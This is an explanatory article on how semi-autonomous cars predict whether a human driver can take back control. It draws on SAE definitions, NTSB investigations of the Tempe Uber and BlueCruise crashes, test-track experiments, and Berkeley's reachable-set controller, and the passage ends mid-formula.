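# Driver models in semi-autonomous vehicles: predicting when a person can take back control, and what happens in rare events

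## What a driver model predicts and why a car needs one

A driver model is a rule, equation or trained program that predicts what a driver will do from the driver's state and the traffic situation. A semi-autonomous car needs one because software steers and controls speed for part of the trip and a person drives the rest. Each change between them depends on whether the person acts, how soon and how well, none of which the software can control.

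A driver model can be very simple. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that experimenters have often given distracted drivers seven seconds to take back the wheel. A designer who builds a car around that figure is assuming that seven seconds is enough for any driver, and that assumption is a driver model. More elaborate models consider where the driver is looking, how dense the traffic is or how that particular driver has behaved before.

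### What Level 2 and Level 3 ask of the person

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineers' association. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (automation that can drive wherever a typically skilled person could). Semi-autonomous cars mostly involve Levels 2 and 3, which differ in what the person has to do.

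At Level 2 the automation steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, notices what the automation misses and takes over immediately when necessary. In a plain-language chart, SAE (2021) tells drivers, "You must constantly supervise these support features." The driver cannot count on a warning. If the car drifts towards a barrier, the driver is responsible for noticing, even when the system allows hands-free driving.

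At Level 3 the automation does all of the driving under set conditions, such as in a traffic jam on a motorway. The person may do other things but must stay ready to take over. SAE International calls this person a "fallback-ready user", meaning someone who is able to drive and is receptive to both a request to take over and an obvious fault in the vehicle. Being receptive requires less attention than monitoring, just as people can notice a ringing telephone without having watched it. The person in a Level 3 car should therefore react to a burst tyre, because the car pulls to one side, but does not have to notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror.

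A takeover is the transfer of control from the automation to the driver, and a takeover request is the car's signal that the driver needs to take over. SAE International calls this signal a "request to intervene". The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) calls it a "transition demand" in its 2021 regulation on automated lane keeping, which requires the displays showing the driver's entertainment to shut off when the demand is issued. In one of SAE International's examples, a traffic-jam feature comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle and issues the request, and the person takes the wheel and steers around the wreck. The automation has to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, so the person has some time to put down the phone and look up.

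If the driver does not respond, the car may carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, a fallback such as slowing to a stop. Level 3 does not guarantee that the car will stop somewhere safe. It may be able to pull onto a clear shoulder where one exists, but elsewhere it may simply stop in its lane with the hazard lamps on. (SAE International calls this last case a "failure mitigation strategy", but the driver's non-response triggers it too.) A stationary car in a live motorway lane is a hazard, so a car with a fallback still needs to predict whether the driver can take back control.

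These definitions describe the role a design assigns to a person, not what the person actually does. Under SAE International's rules, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user, and a Level 2 driver absorbed in a film is still the driver. A driver model has to account for the person's actual state at that moment.

Manufacturers are moving in both directions between Levels 2 and 3. BMW has left its Level 3 system off the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand, according to *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026). Mercedes is extending its Level 2 software in the United States to hands-free motorway driving and address-to-address trips, beginning with selected California owners in December 2026. The company calls this "Level 2++", according to *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*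 (Bierenkoven), which describes a demonstration. SAE International rejects in-between levels because they blur who is responsible for what, and the Mercedes driver must still watch the road. General Motors plans to introduce an "eyes-off" system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026). Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in Hefei, China, and plans deliveries for 2027, according to *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026).

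### Correcting a driver and handing over to one

A driver model can serve two quite different control decisions.

One use of a driver model is to decide when the car should override or correct a person who is driving. Most drivers who drift towards the edge of the road steer back by themselves, so a car that corrected every drift would be intolerable and perhaps dangerous. But if the car corrected only when the need was certain, it would act too late. Its software therefore has to predict what this driver will do over the next second or two. Automatic emergency braking is a familiar, related kind of control. SAE International classes it as a momentary intervention, which can exist in a car at any level of driving automation and doesn't change the driver's role.

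The other decision is when the car should hand control to a person who is not driving. The software can request a takeover now, request one later or stop the car. The prediction is also harder than it is for someone who is steering, because a person answering emails at Level 3 provides no driving behaviour to extrapolate from. The model has to rely on indirect signs such as gaze, posture and the person's current task.

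Records of ordinary manual driving are only a partial substitute. *Keeping the driver in the loop through semi-automated or manual lane changes* (Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier experiments in which drivers who had been using automation reacted less well in critical situations. The paper's explanation is that drivers judge how hard to brake partly from how an obstacle expands in their view, and that they lose the calibration between what they see and how hard they press the pedal when the car does the braking.

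Level 2 does not fit neatly into either of the two decisions. The person is formally driving throughout, so any intervention counts as a correction. But the person may have had their hands off the wheel and their attention elsewhere for ten minutes, in which case the software's decision is much closer to a handover.

### How much time there is

Takeover time is the time from a takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Experimenters usually need a threshold for "deliberate", and the common one, given by Liang and colleagues, is turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. Some studies end the measurement earlier, when the driver's hands reach the wheel, so reported takeover times are not always comparable.

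The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the moment at which the car reaches the hazard or the limit of its automation, assuming that it holds its speed and lane. When the hazard is an object ahead, the budget follows from the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap to the object divided by the closing speed. Take a gap of 40 m that is closing at 5 m/s:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{40\ \text{m}}{5\ \text{m/s}} = 8\ \text{s}$$

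The driver cannot see metres or seconds, but can see the object grow. Looming is how fast an object ahead grows in the driver's view, approximated by closing speed divided by gap:

$$\text{looming} = \frac{5\ \text{m/s}}{40\ \text{m}} = 0.125\ \text{per second}$$

So the car ahead appears to grow by about an eighth each second. The approximation works because an object of width $w$ at distance $d$ fills a visual angle of roughly $w/d$. If the distance shrinks at speed $v$, the angle grows at $wv/d^2$. Dividing this growth by the angle gives $v/d$. The width cancels, so a lorry and a motorcycle at the same gap and closing speed appear to grow by the same proportion each second.

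Looming is the inverse of TTC, and it rises slowly at first, so a driver who looks up early sees very little happening. In the example, it takes four seconds to double to 0.25 per second, and only two more to double again. In the simulated emergency that Dillmann and colleagues used, the TTC was 4.7 seconds, so looming was about 0.21 per second.

TTC also assumes that the closing speed stays the same. If the car ahead in the example brakes at 3 m/s² and the car behind does not react, the 40 m gap closes in about 3.8 seconds instead of 8. Some handovers have no TTC. When lane markings fade or the motorway ends, the driver has a time budget but sees no object getting closer, so the request may be the only sign of urgency.

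### Why an average cannot settle the handover

The basic test for a handover is that the driver's takeover time must fit within the time budget. It has to fit with room to spare, since takeover time ends at the first input and the driver still has to brake or change lanes. Liang and colleagues therefore write the budget as a sum:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

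Across ten earlier experiments, the buffer averaged 6.0 seconds and the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds. On these figures, what happens after the driver has begun to respond takes up most of the buffer.

An average takeover time is little help in predicting who will fail to take over in time, because the test applies to one driver on one occasion. Suppose there are two groups of 100 drivers (the numbers are invented). Everyone in the first group takes 2.7 seconds, while in the second, 95 people take 2.2 seconds and five take 12.2. Both groups average 2.7 seconds, but with a budget of seven seconds, nobody in the first group fails and five people in the second do. Real takeover times look more like the second group's, in that most drivers respond fairly quickly and a minority take much longer. That minority forms the tail of the distribution, and a designer has to know how long the tail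 is.

Giving everyone a very long budget does not solve this. At 100 km/h, a car must detect a stationary obstacle about 280 m away to give the driver ten seconds. Drivers may also mistake a very early request for a false alarm, and Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes get worse again once the budget is unnecessarily long. Drivers also tend to take longer when they have more time, so a designer cannot assume that a takeover time measured with a seven-second budget will hold with a fifteen-second one.

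### Rare road events and rare driver responses

Every driver model has trouble with two kinds of rare event, which are easily confused. Rare road events are things like a work zone, debris in the lane or a sudden cut-in by another car. Rare driver responses are very late or wrong reactions, which can occur even on an empty, familiar road. A model that predicts well for one kind may fail for the other. For example, it might accurately predict how typical drivers respond to debris but be useless for predicting the response of a driver who has dozed off.

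Road events are scarce in driving data. A fleet can record for months and collect mainly lane keeping and car following. Each kind of event also varies widely, so even a large set of recorded work zones may include few that resemble the next one a car encounters. Better automation also leaves fewer takeovers to learn from, because the car handles more situations by itself.

Late and wrong responses are also scarce because researchers cannot ethically expose sleepy or distracted people to real hazards, so they rely heavily on simulators and fairly small groups of volunteers. Dillmann and colleagues analysed 85 drivers, all recruited from a pool of BMW employees and all with at least 70,000 km of experience. Every driver had experienced the critical takeover in a practice drive before the measured rides. Those choices suited a comparison between types of lane change but would be poor for studying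 the slowest drivers. If one driver in a hundred takes longer than ten seconds, a random sample of 85 has roughly a 43% chance of containing no such driver.

The records can also omit the slowest drivers. A driver who has still not responded when the car reaches the hazard has no takeover time to record, so an average of the recorded times excludes that driver. A model trained on these records may then fail to learn from the few late responses that remain. If 99 of 100 recorded drivers respond in time, a program that always predicts "in time" is 99% accurate but can never identify a driver who will respond late.

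The worst cases combine an unusual event with a bad response. Suppose an event occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving and one response in a hundred is dangerously late. If the two were independent, they would coincide once in a million hours. But a strange scene takes longer to understand, so the two are probably not independent and could coincide considerably more often. Data on ordinary takeovers are not enough to estimate how much more often.

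### The main families of model

Researchers have built four main kinds of driver model. A prediction set is a range of movements or positions that should contain the driver's next actions with a stated probability, so that a controller can check the whole range for danger. A regression is an equation, fitted to past takeovers, that predicts takeover time or the probability of a crash from quantities such as traffic density and time budget. A classifier, trained on labelled examples, puts a driver into a category such as ready or not ready, often using camera and other sensor data. A model of the mental process simulates the steps between seeing and acting, for instance by adding up evidence from looming until the total passes a threshold and the simulated driver brakes.

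## Supervising drivers who did not intervene: the Tempe and BlueCruise crashes and a Swedish test-track experiment

Level 2 automation relies on an unstated driver model in which a person whose job is to watch the road will notice a hazard and act in time. Companies that test more ambitious automation with a human supervisor on board rely on the same assumption. It matters most in a silent failure, when the automation fails to deal with something and issues no takeover request. Three fatal crashes and two test-track experiments show how well the assumption holds in that situation.

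### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental automation, which did all the driving on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. An employee in the driver's seat, the "vehicle operator", had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber's procedures required her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. Her job was similar to a Level 2 driver's, although Uber was trying to build a car that would need no driver.

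The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's sensor records and a camera that faced the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Automation | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
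| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser ranging) registers an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle, with a predicted path outside the car's lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
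| 1.2 | Bicycle fully in the car's path; the software registers an emergency and holds back braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Automation disengages | Starts to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software never predicted that she would cross. It forecast each object's path from its type and recent movement, but discarded the movement record whenever the type changed. Each time it reclassified the woman, it therefore treated her as a new object with no history. The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

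Uber's software began relying on an unwritten driver model 1.2 seconds before the Tempe impact. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently without need, so the software waited one second whenever a situation called for braking harder than 7 m/s². During that second, it checked the hazard, or the operator could take over, but no alert told her that the second had begun. If the danger remained, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently. The NTSB concluded that this strategy assumed an attentive operator who would recognise the hazard and take control in time.

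Uber's design left the braking to the operator, based on a prediction that she would brake in time. That required a very fast response. She had one second and no takeover request, whereas drivers in the ten experiments that Liang and colleagues averaged took 2.65 seconds to respond to a request. The car alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact, when she had already looked up.

She had been streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's built-in tablet, which showed the route and let operators log unusual events, but it recorded no interaction at that point.

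The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and from there a driver who braked as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds would have stopped short of the woman. (The 1.9 seconds is cautious. It comes from subtracting the car's stopping time from the time left, but a braking car takes longer to cover the same ground. Working from the distance instead gives about 2.6 seconds.)

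Earlier in the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the automation sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the operator took manual control three seconds later. One routine response is weak evidence, but it suggests that she could take over when alerted. However, she did not continuously watch for hazards that the car might miss.

Uber had reason to doubt its assumption. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, even though supervisors seldom checked the videos, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Uber had also removed safeguards that mattered more if the assumption was wrong. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one. Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking also switched off whenever Uber's automation was engaged, partly because the two companies' radars interfered with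 each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against "automation complacency", the decline in monitoring that tends to follow when a system seldom fails. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the automation driving, so she had many chances to learn that watching was usually unnecessary. On this view, her inattention was a result of the job that a driver model should have predicted.

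When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the one-second delay, restored the second crew member and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Instead of assuming that the person in the driver's seat was paying attention, it had also installed a camera that tracked this and sounded a chime when they looked away for several seconds.

### Two BlueCruise crashes with a camera watching the driver

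Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on approved motorways, already had a camera of this kind when it was involved in two fatal night-time crashes in early 2024. On 24 February in San Antonio, Texas, a Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit a stopped Hyundai in a Philadelphia work zone at 72.4 mph, where the limit was 45 mph. The impact killed the drivers of the Hyundai and of the broken-down Toyota in front of it. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), neither Mach-E driver braked or steered before impact, and neither car took evasive action.

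In both cars, the driver monitoring system rated the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds. The reasons were different in each case.

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station and kept looking at the central screen. BlueCruise counted a driver as distracted only after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the timer. A driver could therefore look elsewhere about 96% of the time without triggering an alert. This driver triggered two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. In the final five seconds, he alternated between looks of 1 to 1.6 seconds at the screen and brief glances at the road. The NTSB says in one passage that he looked at the road for no more than 0.4 of those five seconds, and in another that he did so for about one second.

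Such short glances are of little use because they reveal little looming. Five seconds before impact, the Honda's image was growing by about a fifth per second, so a 0.2-second glance would have shown it growing by only about 4%. The driver also had little reason to expect a stopped car on a lightly used motorway. The NTSB cites a laboratory experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which people watched short clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time.

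In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver's gaze on the windscreen for the full five seconds, and the system classified her as attentive with high confidence. A still image from two seconds before impact shows her eyes open and her left hand holding what looks like a phone just above the steering wheel. The camera could estimate the direction of her gaze but could not distinguish between looking at the road and looking at an object between her and the road. The NTSB also estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and Ford had not designed the monitoring system to detect impairment. She may have been looking at her phone, looking at the road without taking it in, or alternating between the two, and the gaze record would be the same in each case.

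The cars were unlikely to brake automatically for a stopped vehicle. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle its sensors have never registered as moving, because Ford wanted to avoid false braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not mention this. Ford also told the board that it did not expect current emergency braking systems to respond to a stationary car in such conditions. A driver who has watched the car slow behind moving traffic hundreds of times could easily expect it to do the same for a stopped vehicle.

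The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation, and the Philadelphia crash to alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by the phone. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the San Antonio crash, and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run so far above the speed limit contributed to the Philadelphia one. The board asked Ford to make its driver monitoring detect short distractions that add up over time and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. It also asked Ford to require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and asked the US road safety regulator to require monitoring that can limit driver disengagement and complacency. A Ford spokesperson told CNN, in a story carried by KVIA, that the investigation had found "no quality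 defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is compatible with the board's criticism, which concerns what Ford designed the system to do.

Crash investigators look at cases in which the supervising driver did not intervene, so their reports cannot show how often drivers do. The drivers in all three crashes also had something else competing for their attention, so these crashes do not show whether a driver who is looking at the road will intervene.

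### Drivers who looked at the hazard and still hit it

Researchers in Sweden tested that conclusion. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports test-track experiments with assisted driving that was highly reliable but needed supervision. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020), a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, summarises that work and reports two further analyses of how drivers respond.

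The critical event in the assisted-driving experiments was a "cut-out". The participant's car followed another car along the track while the automation steered and controlled speed. The lead car then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary object, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. The automation did not react to the object or give a warning, so the participant had to steer or brake. Cut-outs are common in everyday traffic, but ones that demand an emergency response are rare enough to surprise people.

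In Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. They crashed even though reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explicitly told them about the system's limits.

Pipkorn compared drivers who were required to keep their hands on the wheel while supervising the automation with drivers who were not. About a third of the drivers responded late or not at all and crashed, and the share was the same in both groups. Drivers with their hands on the wheel did not steer earlier. The study adds a comparison that isolates hand position, but it should not count as an independent replication of the 2018 result, since the scenario is the same and Victor helped to supervise the thesis.

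To respond, a driver has to see the object, realise that the car will not avoid it, put their hands on the wheel and then steer. A hands-on requirement shortens only the third step. Drivers who already had their hands on the wheel did not steer sooner, which suggests that the delay came from an earlier step.

The proposed explanation is that the drivers were watching but expected the car to steer. Everyone who crashed in the 2018 experiments reported high trust that the automation would handle the conflict. They said afterwards that they had acted too late, or not at all, because they thought the car would avoid the object.

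This explanation calls for caution because people who have just hit something may look for a reason that sounds sensible, and "I thought the car would do it" is an easy one to give. A driver might also decide that a garbage bag is not worth swerving for, although that cannot explain the crashes into the inflatable car. Lack of time cannot fully explain the crashes either, because most participants avoided the object in the same scenario. Pipkorn cites two studies, by Körber and colleagues and by Payre and colleagues, in which people with higher trust in automation responded more slowly and crashed more often. This evidence makes expectation the most plausible cause, but it does not establish how much of the delay expectation accounts for.

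The test track itself is a bigger worry, because participants may reasonably assume that nobody would let them come to harm, which could raise their trust above what they would have on a public road. So 28% is not an estimate of how often supervising drivers fail in traffic. But the experiment does show that a substantial minority can look straight at a hazard, with enough time for most people to avoid it, and still not respond.

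### When the request comes before the hazard

In Pipkorn's second experiment, every driver took back control and nobody crashed. This time the automation took full responsibility for driving, as at Level 3, and participants did not have to supervise it. The car issued a takeover request before the hazard became visible. Each participant encountered the event after a short period of automation, after a longer one and after ordinary manual driving. Their responses and driving were similar in all three conditions, at least for automated periods of under 15 minutes.

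The drivers who were free to stop watching did better than those who had to watch. The supervising drivers seem to have failed to recognize that the car would not handle the hazard. Drivers who received a takeover request did not have to work this out, because they knew from the request that the car would stop handling things. They were already driving manually when the hazard appeared, so they faced it as any other driver would.

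The timing of the takeover request probably matters a great deal. Several earlier simulator experiments found that drivers performed worse after a request than in manual driving. Pipkorn thinks the test track's realism might explain some of the difference from those results, but that the timing of the request is the likelier reason. If the hazard is already visible when the request comes, putting down a tablet and reaching for the wheel uses up time the driver needs to avoid it. A late swerve caused by this lack of time can look like a mental after-effect of automation.

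The two experiments differed in the driver's role as well as in the warning, so comparing them does not isolate the warning's effect. The second also assumes that the car can detect in advance that it will need help, which is difficult. The Tempe software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. In Philadelphia, the Ford's software requested a collision warning only within the last 0.2 seconds, and the board could not establish whether the driver received it. Neither car could have issued a well-timed request, though one would have been valuable in both cases.

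### What gaze and hand position can tell a model

We can write the chance that a supervising driver deals with a silent failure as a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{acts in time}) = P(\text{sees}) \times P(\text{realises} \mid \text{sees}) \times P(\text{moves in time} \mid \text{realises})$$

Here "sees" means that the driver sees the hazard, and "realises" means that the driver understands the car will not deal with it. Gaze is evidence about the first term and hand position is evidence about the third, but neither is much evidence about the second. In the 2018 experiments, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the object, so the whole product was about 0.72 even though reminders had kept people's eyes on the road. A model that predicted a response from every driver whose eyes were on the road would have been wrong about more than a quarter of them.

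Gaze is therefore much better at showing that a driver is not ready to intervene than at showing that one is. Someone who has been looking at a phone for five seconds is very unlikely to respond to a hazard that appears without warning, and a model can safely predict a late response. Someone facing the windscreen might be ready to act, but might also be looking at a phone in front of it, drunk, or waiting for the car to steer. The pattern of glances over the previous half minute is more informative than the latest glance, as the San Antonio alerts show, but it is still only evidence about what the driver sees.

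Hand position is an even weaker predictor. Having hands on the wheel saves the time needed to reach for it, which could matter when the driver already knows what to do. In the cut-out conflict, a hands-on requirement made no measurable difference. Pipkorn leaves open whether it helps in other kinds of conflict or reduces distraction.

The middle term depends on what the driver has come to expect, which cameras can't measure directly. A model might estimate it from how the driver responded to earlier failures, or from how long the automation has gone without one. Both are awkward to use. Failures are rare, so a model has little history to learn from for most drivers, and a long run without failures itself leads a driver to expect the car to handle whatever happens.

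## The Berkeley controller that corrects the driver

When a person is steering, the car can record how they steer as well as their gaze and hand position. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used this evidence to build a controller that leaves the person driving and corrects the steering only when the predicted path looks unsafe. *Safe semi-autonomous control with enhanced driver modeling* (Vasudevan, Shia and colleagues, 2012) described the first version, and *Semiautonomous Vehicular Control Using Driver Modeling* (Shia, Gao and colleagues, 2014) described a later one that ran in real time.

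### Treating the driver as a disturbance

Earlier systems did not try to predict the driver. They treated the driver's input as a disturbance, like a gust of wind, that could take any value within the car's physical limits. The software calculated the car's reachable set, meaning all the positions the car could occupy within a given time, and intervened if an obstacle lay inside it. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017) describes Volvo's City Safety as one such system. Below 35 mph, City Safety calculated where the car could be over the next 500 milliseconds and checked whether it had detected an object there.

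The method works over half a second because the car cannot go far from its current path in that time. Suppose that it can accelerate sideways at up to 8 m/s², which is near the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. Its sideways reach after $t$ seconds is $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 8\times 0.5^2 = 1\ \text{m} \qquad\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\times 8\times 2^2 = 16\ \text{m}$$

After half a second, the reachable set is only a little wider than the car's own lane, which is about 3.5 m across on a motorway. After two seconds it covers several lanes on each side, so it nearly always contains another vehicle or a barrier. A car that intervened whenever the set contained an obstacle would be impossible to drive.

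Fast driving requires the longer horizon. A car travelling at speed $v$ with braking deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, so it has to start braking at least $v/2a$ seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², half a second is enough only up to 8 m/s (29 km/h). At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car needs 1.9 seconds.

Early corrections can also be much gentler. Moving a car 1.5 m sideways in half a second takes an acceleration of 12 m/s², more than the tyres can supply. Over two seconds, it takes only 0.75 m/s². Vasudevan and colleagues argue that ignoring the driver's likely behaviour had restricted controllers to emergency manoeuvres, and that predicting further ahead would make the car safer and the manoeuvres less aggressive.

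The reachable set is so large because it includes everything the driver could do, such as swerving into the barrier for no reason. Shia and colleagues object that a system cannot treat the driver as a "malicious agent" over longer horizons. In *Cars, Drivers and the Road*, slides on the project, Bajcsy calls the set "too big" and proposes to shrink it using evidence of what drivers actually do.

### From posture to a steering correction

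The Berkeley controller starts by using a sensor to track the positions of the driver's joints, which show, for example, whether the driver has taken a hand off the wheel to reach for something. In the group's laboratory, the sensor could be an ordinary video camera or a Kinect, Microsoft's depth-sensing camera. The driver's posture is useful because it can change before the car's path does. A driver who has just picked up a phone may still be in the middle of the lane, but is more likely to drift out of it over the next two seconds than one with both hands on the wheel.

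The software then predicts a set of likely trajectories from what happened in similar conditions before. *Probabilistic driver modeling to characterize human behavior for semiautonomous framework*, a related paper from the group, describes an algorithm that sorts an individual's past driving into scenarios and collects the trajectories that driver followed in each one. When a similar scenario comes up, those trajectories become the prediction. The prediction for the same place on the road can therefore differ from one driver to another, and can change when a driver is texting rather than attentive.

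Next, the controller compares the predicted set with the part of the road where the car can travel safely. If the whole set fits inside, the driver's steering goes through unchanged. If part of it overlaps an obstacle or crosses the road edge, the controller looks for the smallest correction that makes the path safe. In simplified form, with $\hat\delta$ as the steering angle predicted from the driver and $\delta$ as the angle that the car applies:

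$$\min_{\delta}\ |\delta-\hat\delta| \quad\text{subject to the car staying in the safe area}$$

Suppose the driver is about to hold the wheel straight, but any angle between 2 and 6 degrees to the left would avoid a parked lorry. The controller applies 2 degrees. It does not optimise for comfort or for returning the car to the centre of its lane.

In this design, the person remains the driver throughout and the car's share of control grows with the size of the correction, so the system never makes a clear-cut decision about who should drive. The project's description on CPS-VO, a website for research on computer-controlled physical systems, gives the same aim more generally as a car whose degree of autonomy changes continuously with the certified uncertainty about the driver and the surroundings. Asking someone who has stopped driving to take over is a separate problem.

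Both papers report an experiment with several drivers. Adding posture improved the researchers' measures of how informative the predictions were and how useful the resulting interventions were. This is evidence that posture helps predict where the car will go next. It is weaker evidence that the controller would prevent crashes, because the researchers chose the measures themselves and did not compare crash rates on real roads.

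*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), a paper on in-car software agents that interact with the driver, argues that the field still lacks good evidence about which interventions help. Its proposed dataset would record every action the software takes, the rule that selected it, and when the software did nothing. Without those records, an intervention might look helpful only because the software used it in easier situations or with more responsive drivers.

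The Berkeley group first studied distracted driving in a computer simulation, but participants complained that it did not feel like driving. *Experimental Design for Human-in-the-Loop Driving Simulations* (Driggs-Campbell, Bellegarda and colleagues, 2014) describes the replacement, a seat on a platform that tilts, turns and moves up and down to imitate the forces in a car. A phone app distracts the driver with a question every 30 to 60 seconds and records when the driver picks up the phone. Conductive paint on the steering wheel detects the driver's hands.

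To avoid distressing participants, the group planned to use only animals, vehicles and inanimate objects as obstacles in the new simulator. The resulting data cannot show how a driver reacts to a pedestrian stepping into the road, one of the rare events where a correction would matter most.

### The empirical reachable set

In 2017, Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues formalized the prediction step as the empirical reachable set, the smallest region that contains a chosen share of observed driver trajectories.

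The calculation starts with $N$ recorded trajectories, all shifted to begin at the same point. They must all come from one "mode", such as lane keeping or lane changing, because a single region drawn around two different kinds of behaviour would include a lot of space that neither uses. Let $\alpha$ be the share of trajectories to keep and $\lambda(\Delta)$ the size of a region $\Delta$. The method finds

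$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lambda(\Delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{x_i\in\Delta\}\ \ge\ \alpha$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{x_i\in\Delta\}$ is 1 if the whole of trajectory $x_i$ lies inside the region and 0 otherwise.

In an invented example, nine of ten lane-keeping trajectories stay within 0.3 m of the lane centre, and one drifts 1.5 m to the left. With $\alpha=1$, the region has to include the drift, so it is 1.8 m across at its widest. With $\alpha=0.9$, the method can drop one trajectory. It drops the one that drifts, which shrinks the region to 0.6 m.

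To solve the problem on a computer, the researchers describe the region by an upper boundary $\overline{x}$ and a lower boundary $\underline{x}$, each with one value for every time step. Each trajectory also gets a switch $b_i$, which is 1 if the method keeps the trajectory and 0 if it drops it:

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{\overline{x},\,\underline{x},\,b}\quad & \text{area}(\overline{x},\underline{x})\\ \text{subject to}\quad & b_i(\overline{x}-x_i)\ge 0\\ & b_i(\underline{x}-x_i)\le 0\\ & \textstyle\sum_i b_i\ge N\alpha,\quad b_i\in\{0,1\}\end{aligned}$$

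When $b_i=1$, the first two constraints force the trajectory to lie between the boundaries. When $b_i=0$, they have no effect. The last constraint keeps enough trajectories. (The paper prints $N(1-\alpha)$ in this line, but its own definition of the set requires $N\alpha$.)

One difficulty is that $b_i$ multiplies $\overline{x}$, and both are unknown, so the constraints are not linear. The paper replaces them with linear constraints, which simplify to

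$$\overline{x}\ \ge\ b_i\,x_i+(1-b_i)\,x_{\min}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \underline{x}\ \le\ b_i\,x_i+(1-b_i)\,x_{\max}$$

where $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values in the data at each time step. A kept trajectory still has to lie between the boundaries. For a dropped one, the constraints require only that the upper boundary is above the lowest data point and the lower boundary is below the highest, which is true anyway. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

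The alternative is to try every combination of trajectories to drop, which quickly becomes impractical. There are about 3.9 million ways to drop four trajectories out of 100, and checking them all took 311 seconds in the researchers' test, compared with 0.04 seconds for their program. Their program also slows down as it drops more trajectories from dense data, and a basic version of it often hit a ten-minute limit.

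The researchers score a set in two ways. Accuracy is the share of new trajectories, ones that the method did not use to build the set, that lie inside it:

$$A=\frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{j=1}^{N_T}\mathbb{1}\{x_j\in\Delta_j\}$$

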